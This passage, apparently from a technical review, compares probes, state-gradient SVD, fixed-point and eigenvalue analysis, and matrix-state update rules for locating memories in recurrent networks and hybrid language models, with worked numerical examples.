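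They also link the probes' slightly better-than-chance accuracy after step 32 to the small influence that remains, but the accuracy may have a simpler explanation. An opening token always differs from both tokens in the cycle before it. A state that holds only the two tokens in play after step 32 therefore rules out two of the ten candidates and raises the accuracy of a guess from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

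The gradient method is meant to work without labels, but this experiment used them twice. When Verwimp and colleagues averaged the gradients over all positions, the singular values declined with delay. The 16-step phases appeared only when they averaged over opening tokens, which they could identify because they had generated the data. They then used the five directions found by the labelled probe to separate the gradients for the count from those for the token's identity. The experiment is good evidence that gradients follow a memory when someone already knows which positions and directions to examine, but it doesn't show that the SVD would have discovered the cycle or the count in unlabelled text.

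### Two inputs that fade at different rates

In a very small network, one can work out the results of both methods exactly. Suppose a network receives two numbers at each step, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of everything else. It stores them in separate units:

Aₜ = 0.9 Aₜ₋₁ + aₜ

Bₜ = 0.5 Bₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The network's output reads only A, so it never uses b.

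An input's effect on its unit shrinks by the same factor at every step, so the gradient at delay τ is 0.9^τ for a and 0.5^τ for b. These are also the singular values. For the best linear probe, the share of an input's variance that it can explain is the squared gradient divided by the variance of the unit. The variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, for A and 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3, for B. This gives:

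| Delay | Gradient for a | Gradient for b | Variance of a explained | Variance of b explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 6.6% | 0.07% |

At delay 0, the gradients are equal, but the probe does four times as well on unit B as on unit A. Unit A still holds many older inputs at nearly full strength. These act as noise when decoding the newest input with a probe, but they don't affect the gradient.

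The highest probe score in the table is for an input that the network never uses. The gradient of 1 for b at delay 0 is just as misleading. At longer delays the gradient is larger for a, but only by coincidence, because every number in the table would stay the same if the output read B instead of A. Only a test that involves the output, such as changing B and checking whether the output changes, can show which input matters.

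Whether the network remembers the value of a from five steps ago depends on what the output needs. A linear output could explain at most 6.6 per cent of that value's variance, so the probe's score is the right measure if the output has to reproduce it. But if the output needs the recent trend in a, unit A holds it exactly, as a sum that gives older values less weight. A probe trained to predict that sum would be perfect, so the low score partly reflects the choice of label.

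The choice between variance explained and classification accuracy also matters. The older terms in B can never add up to more than 1, so the sign of B always matches the latest b. A probe that explains 75 per cent of the variance can therefore classify b with 100 per cent accuracy. For a, the accuracy is about 68 per cent. A non-linear probe could also recover earlier values of b from B by reading off the latest b, subtracting it, doubling the remainder and repeating. With exact arithmetic, this recovers every past b. If the network stored B with only eight binary digits, the procedure would work for about eight steps.

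### How the gradient and the probe are related

For linear networks with independent inputs, one formula connects the two methods. White, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, show that the best linear probe's score at delay τ is

m(τ) = gᵀ C⁻¹ g

Here g is the state gradient for a single input at that delay, and C is the covariance matrix of the state. The probe's score is therefore a squared gradient relative to how much the state varies for all other reasons. This formula puts the state on a common scale, as Verwimp and colleagues' normalisation does for the embeddings.

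Without noise, the scores over all delays add up to the number of units. In the example, the scores for a and for b each add up to 1, so both units have the same total linear memory. Three quarters of B's total comes from the latest input, while A's total is spread over many steps.

Slower forgetting always makes gradients last longer but doesn't always improve recall. White and colleagues simulated noisy networks of 400 units that rotated the state at random and shrank it slightly at each step. They measured how many steps back a linear probe could recover inputs before its score fell below one half. Recall improved as they reduced the shrinkage to about 1 per cent per step, but got worse below that because too many old inputs interfered with one another.

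Dobson and Ragni's networks that keep the size of each input's effect steady have a similar weakness, because the inputs share too few state directions. One of these networks was trained to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 100, but it did no better than always answering 1, the average of the correct answers.

Noise inside the network increases the difference between the two methods' results. If unit A also received random noise with the same variance as its input, every probe score for a would halve, but the gradients would stay the same. In a simulation of a noisy network with 1,000 tanh units, *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity* (2025) found that the total score rose by less and less with each additional unit the probe read. In a noise-free linear network, each unit would have added 1 to the total.

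### Inputs that reveal one another

The inputs so far were independent of each other, unlike words in a text. When inputs are related, a probe can score well on an old input even if that input no longer affects the state.

Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, analysed a single linear unit whose inputs change slowly. In one case, neighbouring inputs had a correlation of about 0.9, which faded with distance. If the unit's recurrent weight is zero, it holds only the latest input, so the gradient for every earlier input is exactly zero. Yet a linear probe would explain 37 per cent of the variance of the input five steps before the latest, because the two inputs are correlated. By Marzen's formula, the probe's scores over all past inputs would add up to about 5.5, although the limit for one unit with independent inputs is 1.

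The same problem arose with the drone's old positions, where the solution was to compare the probe with a baseline given only the current position. The gradient provides another check. If the probe scores high but the gradient is exactly zero at every position, either the probe is predicting the old input from later ones, or the input's effect is too abrupt to show up in a gradient.

Marzen's analysis also shows that a unit that remembers more is not always more useful. As the recurrent weight approached 1, the unit's total memory score for past inputs rose to about 20, but its ability to predict future inputs fell to zero. A recurrent weight of zero gave the best predictions for these inputs. With inputs that had both a fast and a slow component, the best weight was about 0.8, so some memory helped, but the weight that maximised the memory score still gave the worst predictions.

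Correlations between inputs also affect what a network learns to store. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the correlation between the two most recent inputs predicts how much memory a linear network will keep after training. Probe scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets, because the data change both the network's memory and what a probe can infer without that memory.

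### A secure memory with almost no gradient

The opposite failure occurs in a unit that works like a light switch:

sₜ = tanh(3 sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Without input, the state settles at 0.995 if it was positive and at −0.995 if it was negative. From either value, inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 can't change its sign, however long they continue, but a single input of +4 or −4 can. If such large inputs are rare and all others stay between −1.3 and 1.3, the state acts as what engineers call a latch, and its sign records the last large input indefinitely. A linear probe can read this sign with 100 per cent accuracy after five or five thousand steps.

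To compute the gradient, note that each step multiplies a small change in the state by 3(1 − s²). At s = 0.995 this factor is about 0.03. Suppose an input of +4 switches the state from negative to positive and no further input follows. The gradient with respect to that input then develops as follows:

| Delay | Gradient | Accuracy of a probe for the input's sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 100% |
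| 1 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00000005 | 100% |

Replacing the +4 with −4 would change this network's state from 0.995 to −0.995 and keep it there, yet its singular values are those of a network that forgets almost everything within two steps. The unit at tanh(5), described earlier, had the same problem at a single step, and in a latch the problem compounds at every step.

Averaging over many positions is unlikely to help at long delays. In theory, if the large inputs could take any value, a few would land so close to the switching point that a tiny change would decide the outcome, and the enormous gradients at those positions would bring the average up to a sensible value. But the range of inputs for which this happens shrinks by a factor of about three per step. At delay 20 it is about a billionth wide, so a text of 70,000 words would almost certainly contain no such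 position.

### Why robust storage and large gradients conflict

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that this is a general problem. They considered networks that store a bit by keeping the state near one of several attractors, which are states or sets of states that the network returns to after a small disturbance. The two resting values of the latch are attractors. In a region around an attractor, every step pulls nearby states closer together. While the state stays in that region, bounded noise can't dislodge it, but the derivative of the current state with respect to an earlier one shrinks towards zero.

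Outside that region, steps can push nearby states apart. The gradients then persist, but the effects of noise can also grow until the state ends up near the wrong attractor. In *Credit Assignment through Time*, Bengio and Frasconi describe a choice between storing bits reliably, which makes gradients vanish, and preserving gradients, which leaves the stored bits vulnerable to noise.

This is because irrelevant noise in an old input and a small deliberate change to that input reach the state by the same route, so a network that suppresses one also suppresses the other.

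Bengio and colleagues studied training, which depends on the same kind of gradients. They tried to train a single latching unit to hold one bit through a stretch of noise, and success became rare as the stretch grew longer. Networks trained on natural text may still contain more than a few latches, because such text has plenty of short dependencies alongside the long ones, and Bengio and colleagues also observed that training on short sequences first quickly brings the unit to the right kind of solution.

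Some networks have latches by design. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) built a recurrent unit with two stable values, modelled on biological neurons that can hold information indefinitely. Each unit's only recurrent connection was to itself, yet the network did much better than standard ones on tasks that required very long memory. A state-gradient analysis would probably miss the memories that gave it this advantage.

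This is the most serious weakness of state gradients as a method for finding memories. Among memories stored in this way, the more firmly the network holds a bit, the lower the bit ranks by gradient, so the ranking is systematically wrong and not just noisy.

The proof doesn't cover every kind of memory. If an LSTM's forget gate is at 1 and its input gate is at 0, the cell keeps its value. The direct gradient through the cell stays at 1, so a disturbance to the cell neither grows nor fades. The LSTM in the repetition experiment probably stored its opening tokens in a similar way, at least for the first 16 steps. Its singular values stayed large and even rose before the token was due, whereas in a latch they would have collapsed almost immediately. The two methods therefore agreed at step 32 on a network whose memory happened to suit the gradient method.

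Researchers without labels can avoid the problem by making large changes to the input instead of small ones. They can replace an old input with a different one, rerun the network with the rest of the sequence unchanged, and record how far the state moves. For the latch, replacing +4 with −4 moves the state by about 1.8 at delay 0 and by 1.99 from delay 2 onwards. For Marzen's unit with no recurrence, replacing an old input does not move the state, even though the probe scores well. Applying the SVD to many such differences would rank state directions much as the gradient method does, but would include memories that small changes can't reveal. However, the result depends on which replacements the researcher chooses.

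### What to do when the methods disagree

When a probe scores well but the gradient is small, the natural next test is to replace the old input. If the state changes, the network has a latch or some other saturated memory. If it doesn't, the probe was relying on later inputs. When the gradient is large but the probe does poorly, the input may share its direction with many others, as in unit A, or the network may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't use. A non-linear probe, or a label for a combination of inputs, can help distinguish these cases. Even when the methods agree, the network may not use the information, as b at delay 0 shows.

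| | Probe | State gradient with SVD |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Recorded states and a label for each one | The network itself and unlabelled sequences, plus labels to select particular positions or name the directions |
| What it measures | How well a classifier or regression of a given type can predict a property from the state | How far small changes in an earlier input move the state |
| When it raises a false alarm | The network never uses the property, or later inputs reveal it | The network never uses the input, or many inputs share a direction and can't be told apart |
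| What it misses | Properties nobody has labelled, and information in a form the probe can't read | Latches and other saturated memories, effects that cancel in the average, and counts that don't depend on which inputs occurred |

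## Finding long-lasting directions from the network's dynamics

A state gradient measures how an input affects later states. Researchers can also study the states themselves to find which directions they spread along, where they settle, and how slowly they return after a disturbance. These analyses don't require labels either, and they can reveal some memories that gradients miss, such as the latch.

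### Directions in which states vary most

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA). A researcher records many states, subtracts their average and takes the SVD of the resulting matrix. The first principal component is the direction along which the states spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The states of trained recurrent networks often vary mostly along a few directions. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the states, which had been spread over many more components before training. In *Interpretability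 of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types, such as playing music or checking the weather. In networks with 20 units, four or five components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance.

However, a direction with high variance does not necessarily hold a long memory. In the earlier example of two units, A keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and B keeps 0.5. If the network multiplied b by five before storing it, B's variance would rise from 1.3 to 33, while A's would stay at 5.3. PCA would then rank B first, although B loses its inputs much sooner.

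A network might not use its high-variance directions to produce its output. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compares two networks trained on the same cycling task, one with small output weights and one with large ones. The first two principal components reproduced the output almost perfectly in the network with small output weights (R² = 0.99) and hardly at all in the one with large output weights (R² = 0.005). Large output weights let a network produce its output from low-variance activity, which PCA ranks low.

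Ease of learning also affects which component a feature appears in. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes non-recurrent networks that had to report one hard feature, whether a sum was odd or even, along with easy ones. The hard feature appeared in the third component when there was one easy feature and in the fourth when there were two, although the networks needed it just as much.

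Barez and colleagues add that real features often overlap, while principal components must be at right angles to each other. In recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how PCA can also produce oscillating components from data that don't oscillate, so the shape of a plot can be misleading. PCA is useful for plotting states, but ranking memories by how long they last requires looking at how the state changes over time.

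### Finding where the state settles

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed starting from fixed points, which are states that the network maps to themselves under a constant input. For a network that updates in steps, the method is:

1. Hold the input constant, usually at zero, and write F(h) for the state that follows h.
2. Take a state that the network visited in normal use and adjust it to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖².
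3. Repeat from many other starting states, and keep the results for which q is close to zero.
4. At each of these points, h\*, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one.
5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J.

The function q is half the squared distance between a state and its successor, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Where q is tiny but not zero, the state drifts so slowly that it may hardly move over a sentence. Sussillo and Barak call these slow points and analyse them as they do fixed points, because a trained network rarely needs a perfect memory. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) uses this approach, sampling 1,000 states from each of two memory periods in a task and examining the largest eigenvalue at the 100 slowest points.

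Minimising q finds both attractors and saddle points, whereas running the network until its state stops changing would find only attractors. Saddle points pull the state in from most directions and push it away along a few.

Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits. Occasional pulses set each bit to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two each had four unstable directions and no obvious purpose. As they gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit, the network's state passed closer to a saddle until it crossed to the other attractor.

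The method would also find the memory in the latch described earlier. With zero input, the latch's two resting values are attractors, separated by an unstable fixed point at 0, so the unit can store one bit.

Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to remember two continuous values. The slow points formed a two-dimensional surface, so the network could hold almost any pair of values.

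### Turning eigenvalues into memory spans

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement Δ becomes approximately JΔ at the next step. An eigenvector r of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, so that J r = λ r. The number λ is its eigenvalue. A displacement along r shrinks to λ^τ of its size after τ steps, which gives the memory a time constant:

time constant = 1 / |ln |λ||

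This is the number of steps it takes for the displacement to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Share left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | almost none |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 49.5 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 90% |

The formula describes decay only if |λ| is below 1. If |λ| is above 1, the displacement grows and the fixed point is unstable. A negative eigenvalue reverses the displacement at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate in a plane.

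Estimates of long time constants are imprecise, because changing the eigenvalue λ from 0.999 to 0.998 halves the estimate. The theory is also weakest for long memories, because the Hartman-Grobman theorem, which justifies the linear approximation, excludes fixed points where an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, and a perfect memory would have such an eigenvalue. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, mention this problem but say that it has not seemed to matter much in practice.

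In the latch, the eigenvalue at each attractor is only about 0.03, although the stored bit can last indefinitely. An eigenvalue measures how long a displacement from one attractor lasts. If the network stores a memory by settling into one attractor rather than another, the eigenvalues don't show how long the memory will last.

### What enters a memory and where it stays

Each eigenvalue has two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network keeps the memory. The left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ, measures how much of an incoming push will enter that memory. In many networks they point in different directions. Suppose J is:

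| | Current unit 1 | Current unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next unit 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Next unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.5. For 0.98, which gives the slower decay, r is (1, 0) and ℓ is (1, 1). If an input pushes the state by (0, 1), only unit 2 changes at first. Ten steps later the displacement is about (0.82, 0.00), so almost all of the input's remaining effect is in unit 1. A push of (1, −1) has no component along ℓ, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The resulting displacement halves at every step, even though this push moved unit 1 as far as the first push moved unit 2.

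To find which words a network will remember, researchers therefore compare the words' effects with ℓ. To find where it stores them, they look along r. Near a fixed point, an input x from τ steps earlier displaces the state by:

J^τ J_in x = Σ λₐ^τ (ℓₐᵀ J_in x) rₐ

J_in is the matrix of derivatives of the state with respect to the current input, which is the state gradient at delay 0. The formula assumes each ℓₐ is scaled so that ℓₐᵀrₐ = 1.

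### How sentiment classifiers add up evidence

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this analysis to LSTMs, GRUs, Elman-style networks and update gate RNNs. They trained each on 500,000 Yelp reviews, on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and on 11,855 sentences from film reviews. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each network.

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay close to a line in the state space. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this line an approximate line attractor. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so the state's position along it determined the prediction. Positive words such as "great" pushed the state towards one end and negative words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other. Neutral words barely moved it.

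The eigenvalues at each fixed point showed that one direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest faded faster. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction would keep about 84 per cent of a word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent. The slowest right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. The matching left eigenvector separated positive words from negative ones and gave neutral words values near zero.

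The network therefore mostly keeps a running score of positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order can do that too, and on the IMDB reviews it was 88.5% accurate, better than any of the recurrent networks. On Yelp the LSTM was 95.1% accurate and the classifier 93.4%, so the LSTM must have been doing more than counting positive and negative words.

Nearly all the other networks had a similar line. One exception was the Elman-style network trained on Yelp, whose state oscillated.

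Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested the linear approximation and found that its prediction of the next state was off by about 10 per cent. When they ran it for many steps, the errors built up, and it classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did. A time constant of 1,000 tokens is therefore an extrapolation from behaviour over a single step. A more direct test would be to push the state along the line, feed the network neutral words and measure how much of the push remains.

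Finding the fixed points and eigenvectors required no labels, but interpreting them did. The networks had trained on reviews labelled positive or negative, and their single output already showed what the line represented. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the weights of a separate classifier, trained on the same kind of labels, to choose positive, negative and neutral words. A slow direction in a language model would be much harder to interpret because the model has one output for every token in its vocabulary.

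### How "not" changes the next word

A running score can't explain how a network processes "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied this problem in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, using a GRU that reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words in each review lowered the accuracy of gated networks by about four percentage points, so these networks used word order.

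Researchers first trained a network on an artificial language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the values of the next four. Ordinary positive and negative words moved the network's state along a line, but these modifiers pushed it off the line, where the network responded differently to the words that followed. The state stayed off the line for as long as each modifier was supposed to have an effect, which was one step for the first and four for the second.

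To find such words in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started the GRU at a point on the line, gave it one word and measured how much J_in changed. They did this for each of the 10,000 most common words. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and from less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". This step required no list of negations or other modifiers.

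After the researchers removed the part along the line, two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the remaining variance in the states that these words produced. Displacements in the two directions faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. To learn what the directions did, the researchers measured how each modifier changed the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words. "Extremely" strengthened the effect of both groups, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive.

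Removing these two directions from the state at every step stopped the network from handling such phrases properly, but it could still add up positive and negative words. Adding modifiers to the simple classifier that ignores word order raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.6 to 95.6 per cent, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU.

Both rankings described so far would have missed this memory, because the top two principal components didn't contain it and its time constants are tiny compared with 1,000 tokens. Searching only for the slowest directions can miss a memory that lasts just four words, even when the network needs it to interpret a sentence correctly.

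A network can also store longer-lasting information in how it responds to input. Hawes and Nolan (2024), in *Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, trained networks to run along a track and stop at a hidden reward, whose location depended on the context. The networks' states formed the same ring in every context, so the ring's shape alone would not have shown where the reward was. The contexts differed in how strongly a given running speed pushed the state towards the reward's position on the ring.

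### Resting states compared with state gradients

State gradients and fixed-point analysis would start from the same matrix if the network's state stayed at one fixed point, because its gradient at delay τ would then be exactly J^τ J_in. On real text, the state keeps moving, and state gradients follow its actual path. Fixed-point analysis uses the derivatives at a fixed point, so it can estimate the gradient at every delay from powers of a single matrix, J, but the estimate is only good while the state stays near that point.

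Fixed-point analysis and state gradients also suit different kinds of memory. In a unit that tracks bracket depth, the value stays constant between brackets, so the fixed points form a line that represents depth itself and not just individual brackets. The value of a unit that adds 1 at every step keeps changing, so fixed-point analysis would miss its count. State gradients miss it too. Fixed-point analysis also avoids cancellation, because it uses a separate Jacobian for each fixed point and doesn't average them.

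Singular values show what a network amplifies over a given number of steps, while eigenvalues show what it would keep in the long run. In the two-unit example, both eigenvalues are below 1, but the largest singular value is 1.12, so one direction grows briefly before it fades. The gap is much larger in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies an image over 50 internal steps. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) analysed a version with 4,096 neurons. At the typical fixed point, the largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.15 and the largest singular value was 3.2, so the network more than tripled a small push in one direction but lost it within a few steps.

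### When the input keeps changing

A fixed point exists only for a particular constant input. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input setting the frequency. Each input had its own fixed point, which disappeared when they removed that input. The eigenvalues at each fixed point closely matched the required frequency, even though the network's state circled far from that point.

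A network reading text receives a new input at every step, so researchers have to choose one input to hold constant. Zero was a reasonable choice for the sentiment networks because it was very close to the average word embedding, and using that average gave the same results. For another network, a zero input might be unlike anything it processed in training.

To handle a changing context, Hannagan froze everything except the state at each internal step and looked for a fixed point. The search succeeded in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, but the fixed point moved at every step. The state was on average 41.4 units from the current fixed point and only 5.9 from the previous one, so it lagged one step behind.

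This network also has a second memory, a running record of which neurons were active together, and the final prediction depends on it. Hannagan had to freeze this record to find the fixed points, so the short time constants of those points describe only the state, not the record. The same caution applies to any model with more than one memory. In a hybrid language model, the attention memory grows with every token, so the model as a whole never returns to the same state.

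### Too many fixed points, or too large a network

A search from many starting states can miss fixed points. An exact search is possible if each unit's response consists of straight segments, but it requires solving a linear system for each combination of segments, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. For 50 units with one bend each, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that the number of systems to solve grows only polynomially if the recurrent weights have low rank, meaning that they act through a few directions. With two such directions, the 50-unit network would require solving on the order of 50², or 2,500, systems.

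Having found many points, researchers still need to interpret them. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues searched from more than 25,000 states of their networks for voice requests, with the input set to zero. They found these numbers of fixed points:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman-style, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Elman-style, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
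| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

There were seven types of request, so these attractors can't correspond one to one with the types. The network's states at the end of each request still formed seven clear groups, so its inputs, as well as its fixed points, helped separate the types. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe how to study the effect of the inputs, but analysed only the fixed points.

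Their results only partly support the popular claim, made in the review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), that networks trained on the same task have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The claim describes most of the sentiment networks well, but for the voice requests, the arrangement depended on the network's type and size. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that what they find in one network holds for another.

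The Jacobian's size is another obstacle. A state of 4,096 numbers has a Jacobian with about 17 million entries, which is manageable. The recurrent state of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 12.6 million numbers, so its full Jacobian would have about 160 trillion entries. Software can estimate the largest eigenvalues without writing out the matrix, but this still requires a suitable resting state.

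### Training a linear description alongside the network

Fixed-point analysis doesn't specify which point to use for a given state. Researchers usually take the nearest one, which may not be the best. Smith and colleagues addressed this by training a second, simpler model together with the recurrent network. At each step, a small helper network reads the simpler model's state aₜ₋₁ and proposes a point eₜ. The model then updates its state with the recurrent network's own derivatives at that point:

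aₜ = eₜ + J(eₜ)(aₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + J_in(eₜ) xₜ

This is a switching linear model because each update is linear but the matrices change with eₜ. Training penalises any eₜ that isn't close to a fixed point and any difference between aₜ and the recurrent network's state.

On the three-bit memory task, this model reproduced whole sequences with much less error than the standard method, which had to restart from the true state at every step. On another task, a 128-unit network received two noisy signals and had to add up whichever one the context specified. The model used one line of resting states for each context. Only one direction had an eigenvalue of 1, and the others decayed quickly.

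However, training the two together can change the network. An ordinary GRU solved the three-bit task with firmly stable attractors and saddles between them. With joint training, it used eight points that were only just stable, with no saddles between them. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an already trained GRU, but the solution hardly changed in the task with two signals. The method is useful for building a network that is easier to analyse, but it may give the wrong account of an already trained network.

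### Tracing a memory through individual units

A slow direction usually involves many units, and its eigenvector doesn't show which of them the network could do without. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, looked for the units that carry a particular fact from input to output, which they call information relays. They divide the units into a set Y_R and the remainder Y₀, and measure:

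I_R = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y₀)

This is the information that the input, the output and the units in Y_R share but the remaining units don't contain. Testing every possible set would take too long in a large network, so the method starts with all the units and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information.

Hintze and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 recurrent units each. In one task, a network watched a moving block and, after a delay, had to report its size, direction and brightness. Setting the units identified as carrying one fact to zero harmed the network's answers about that fact more than its other answers. Unlike a slow eigenvalue alone, this is evidence that the network used the information. Most facts were spread over several units, and many units carried more than one fact.

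In GRUs and LSTMs, each fact stayed in much the same units after about three steps. In simple networks, facts moved from unit to unit when the delay in training was always the same, but stayed largely in place when it varied between one and five steps.

Unlike the other methods here, this one requires labels, because someone has to specify the facts to trace. It also looks at units rather than directions, so if a memory rotates in the plane of two units, the method will show it moving back and forth between them, while the eigenvectors will show a single fixed plane. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two simple tasks and that very large networks could be a problem.

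## Reading the matrix-shaped memory of current language models

The methods described so far treat the state as a list of numbers. In Qwen3.5 and similar models, each recurrent layer instead keeps a set of matrices and uses fixed rules to write to, erase from and read from them. These rules limit what a memory can look like, which helps in searching for one.

### How Gated DeltaNet writes, forgets and reads

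The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*. Each layer has several heads, and each head has its own matrix S. For every token, a head computes three vectors: a value v (what to store), a key k (the address to store it at) and a query q (the address to read from). The simplest design of this kind, linear attention, only adds:

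Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. It has rank one, meaning its SVD has one non-zero singular value. The vector o is the head's output.

Suppose the matrix starts empty and a token has the value (2, 1) and the key (1, 0). The matrix then has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The query (1, 0) returns (2, 1), the stored value. The query (0, 1) returns zeros, and the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 60 per cent of the value because it partly matches the key. A matrix with 128 columns has room for at most 128 keys at right angles to one another. If there are more keys, some must overlap, and a query for one value also returns parts of others.

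Gated DeltaNet makes room in two ways. A gate α between 0 and 1 shrinks the whole matrix, and a write strength β between 0 and 1 sets how far the new value replaces whatever the matrix already holds at that key:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

In the example, suppose the next token has the same key and the value (0, 3), and α is 1. Linear attention returns the sum of the two values, (2, 4). Gated DeltaNet returns (0, 3) if β is 1, and their average, (1, 2), if β is 0.5.

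*PACE* (2026), which compresses these states to four bits per number, rearranges the rule:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ kₜᵀ, where uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ)

Each token therefore still adds one rank-one matrix, but that matrix contains only the part of the value that the state doesn't already return for that key. When the text repeats a fact that the state already holds at full strength, the repetition adds almost nothing.

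The gates also show how fast a memory fades. If no later key overlaps with a stored key, the stored pair is multiplied by the gate α at every token, so gates of 0.99 leave 37 per cent of it after 100 tokens. A researcher can record the gates while the model processes a text, without looking for fixed points.

Each layer also keeps a short history of recent inputs. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that a small convolution mixes this history with the current token before the layer computes its key, value and query. Copying only the matrices from one run to another therefore omits part of the memory.

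### How Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 differ

Mamba-2 has the gate but can't replace the value at a single key. RWKV-7, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, has more flexible forms of both:

| Model | Update | How it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ | One gate shrinks everything equally |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ | One gate, plus replacement at the current key |
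| RWKV-7 | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (diag(wₜ) − κₜ (aₜ ⊙ κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜ kₜᵀ | A separate gate for each column, plus removal at a key κ that can differ from the key k it writes to |

Each head in RWKV-7 has a 64 × 64 matrix whose column gates w stay between about 0.55 and 1. The vector a sets how much to remove from each column. Peng and colleagues prove that a fixed number of such layers can recognise any regular language, so they can track, for example, whether a text has contained an odd or even number of minus signs.

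Yang and colleagues tested how often models with 1.3 billion parameters could find a number hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet found it 92.2 per cent of the time, Mamba-2 56.2 per cent, and DeltaNet, which replaces values but has no gate, 18.6 per cent. On an easier task with about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4, so a gate can also erase information the model will need.

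All three rules multiply the old state only from the right, so a stored pair v kᵀ can shrink and its key vector can change direction, but its value vector keeps its direction. In RWKV-7 the key vector changes direction even without any removal, because the columns decay at different rates. A direction fitted to the whole matrix just after a write may no longer match the stored pair fifty tokens later, but the value direction still will.

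### Why methods for vectors fit poorly

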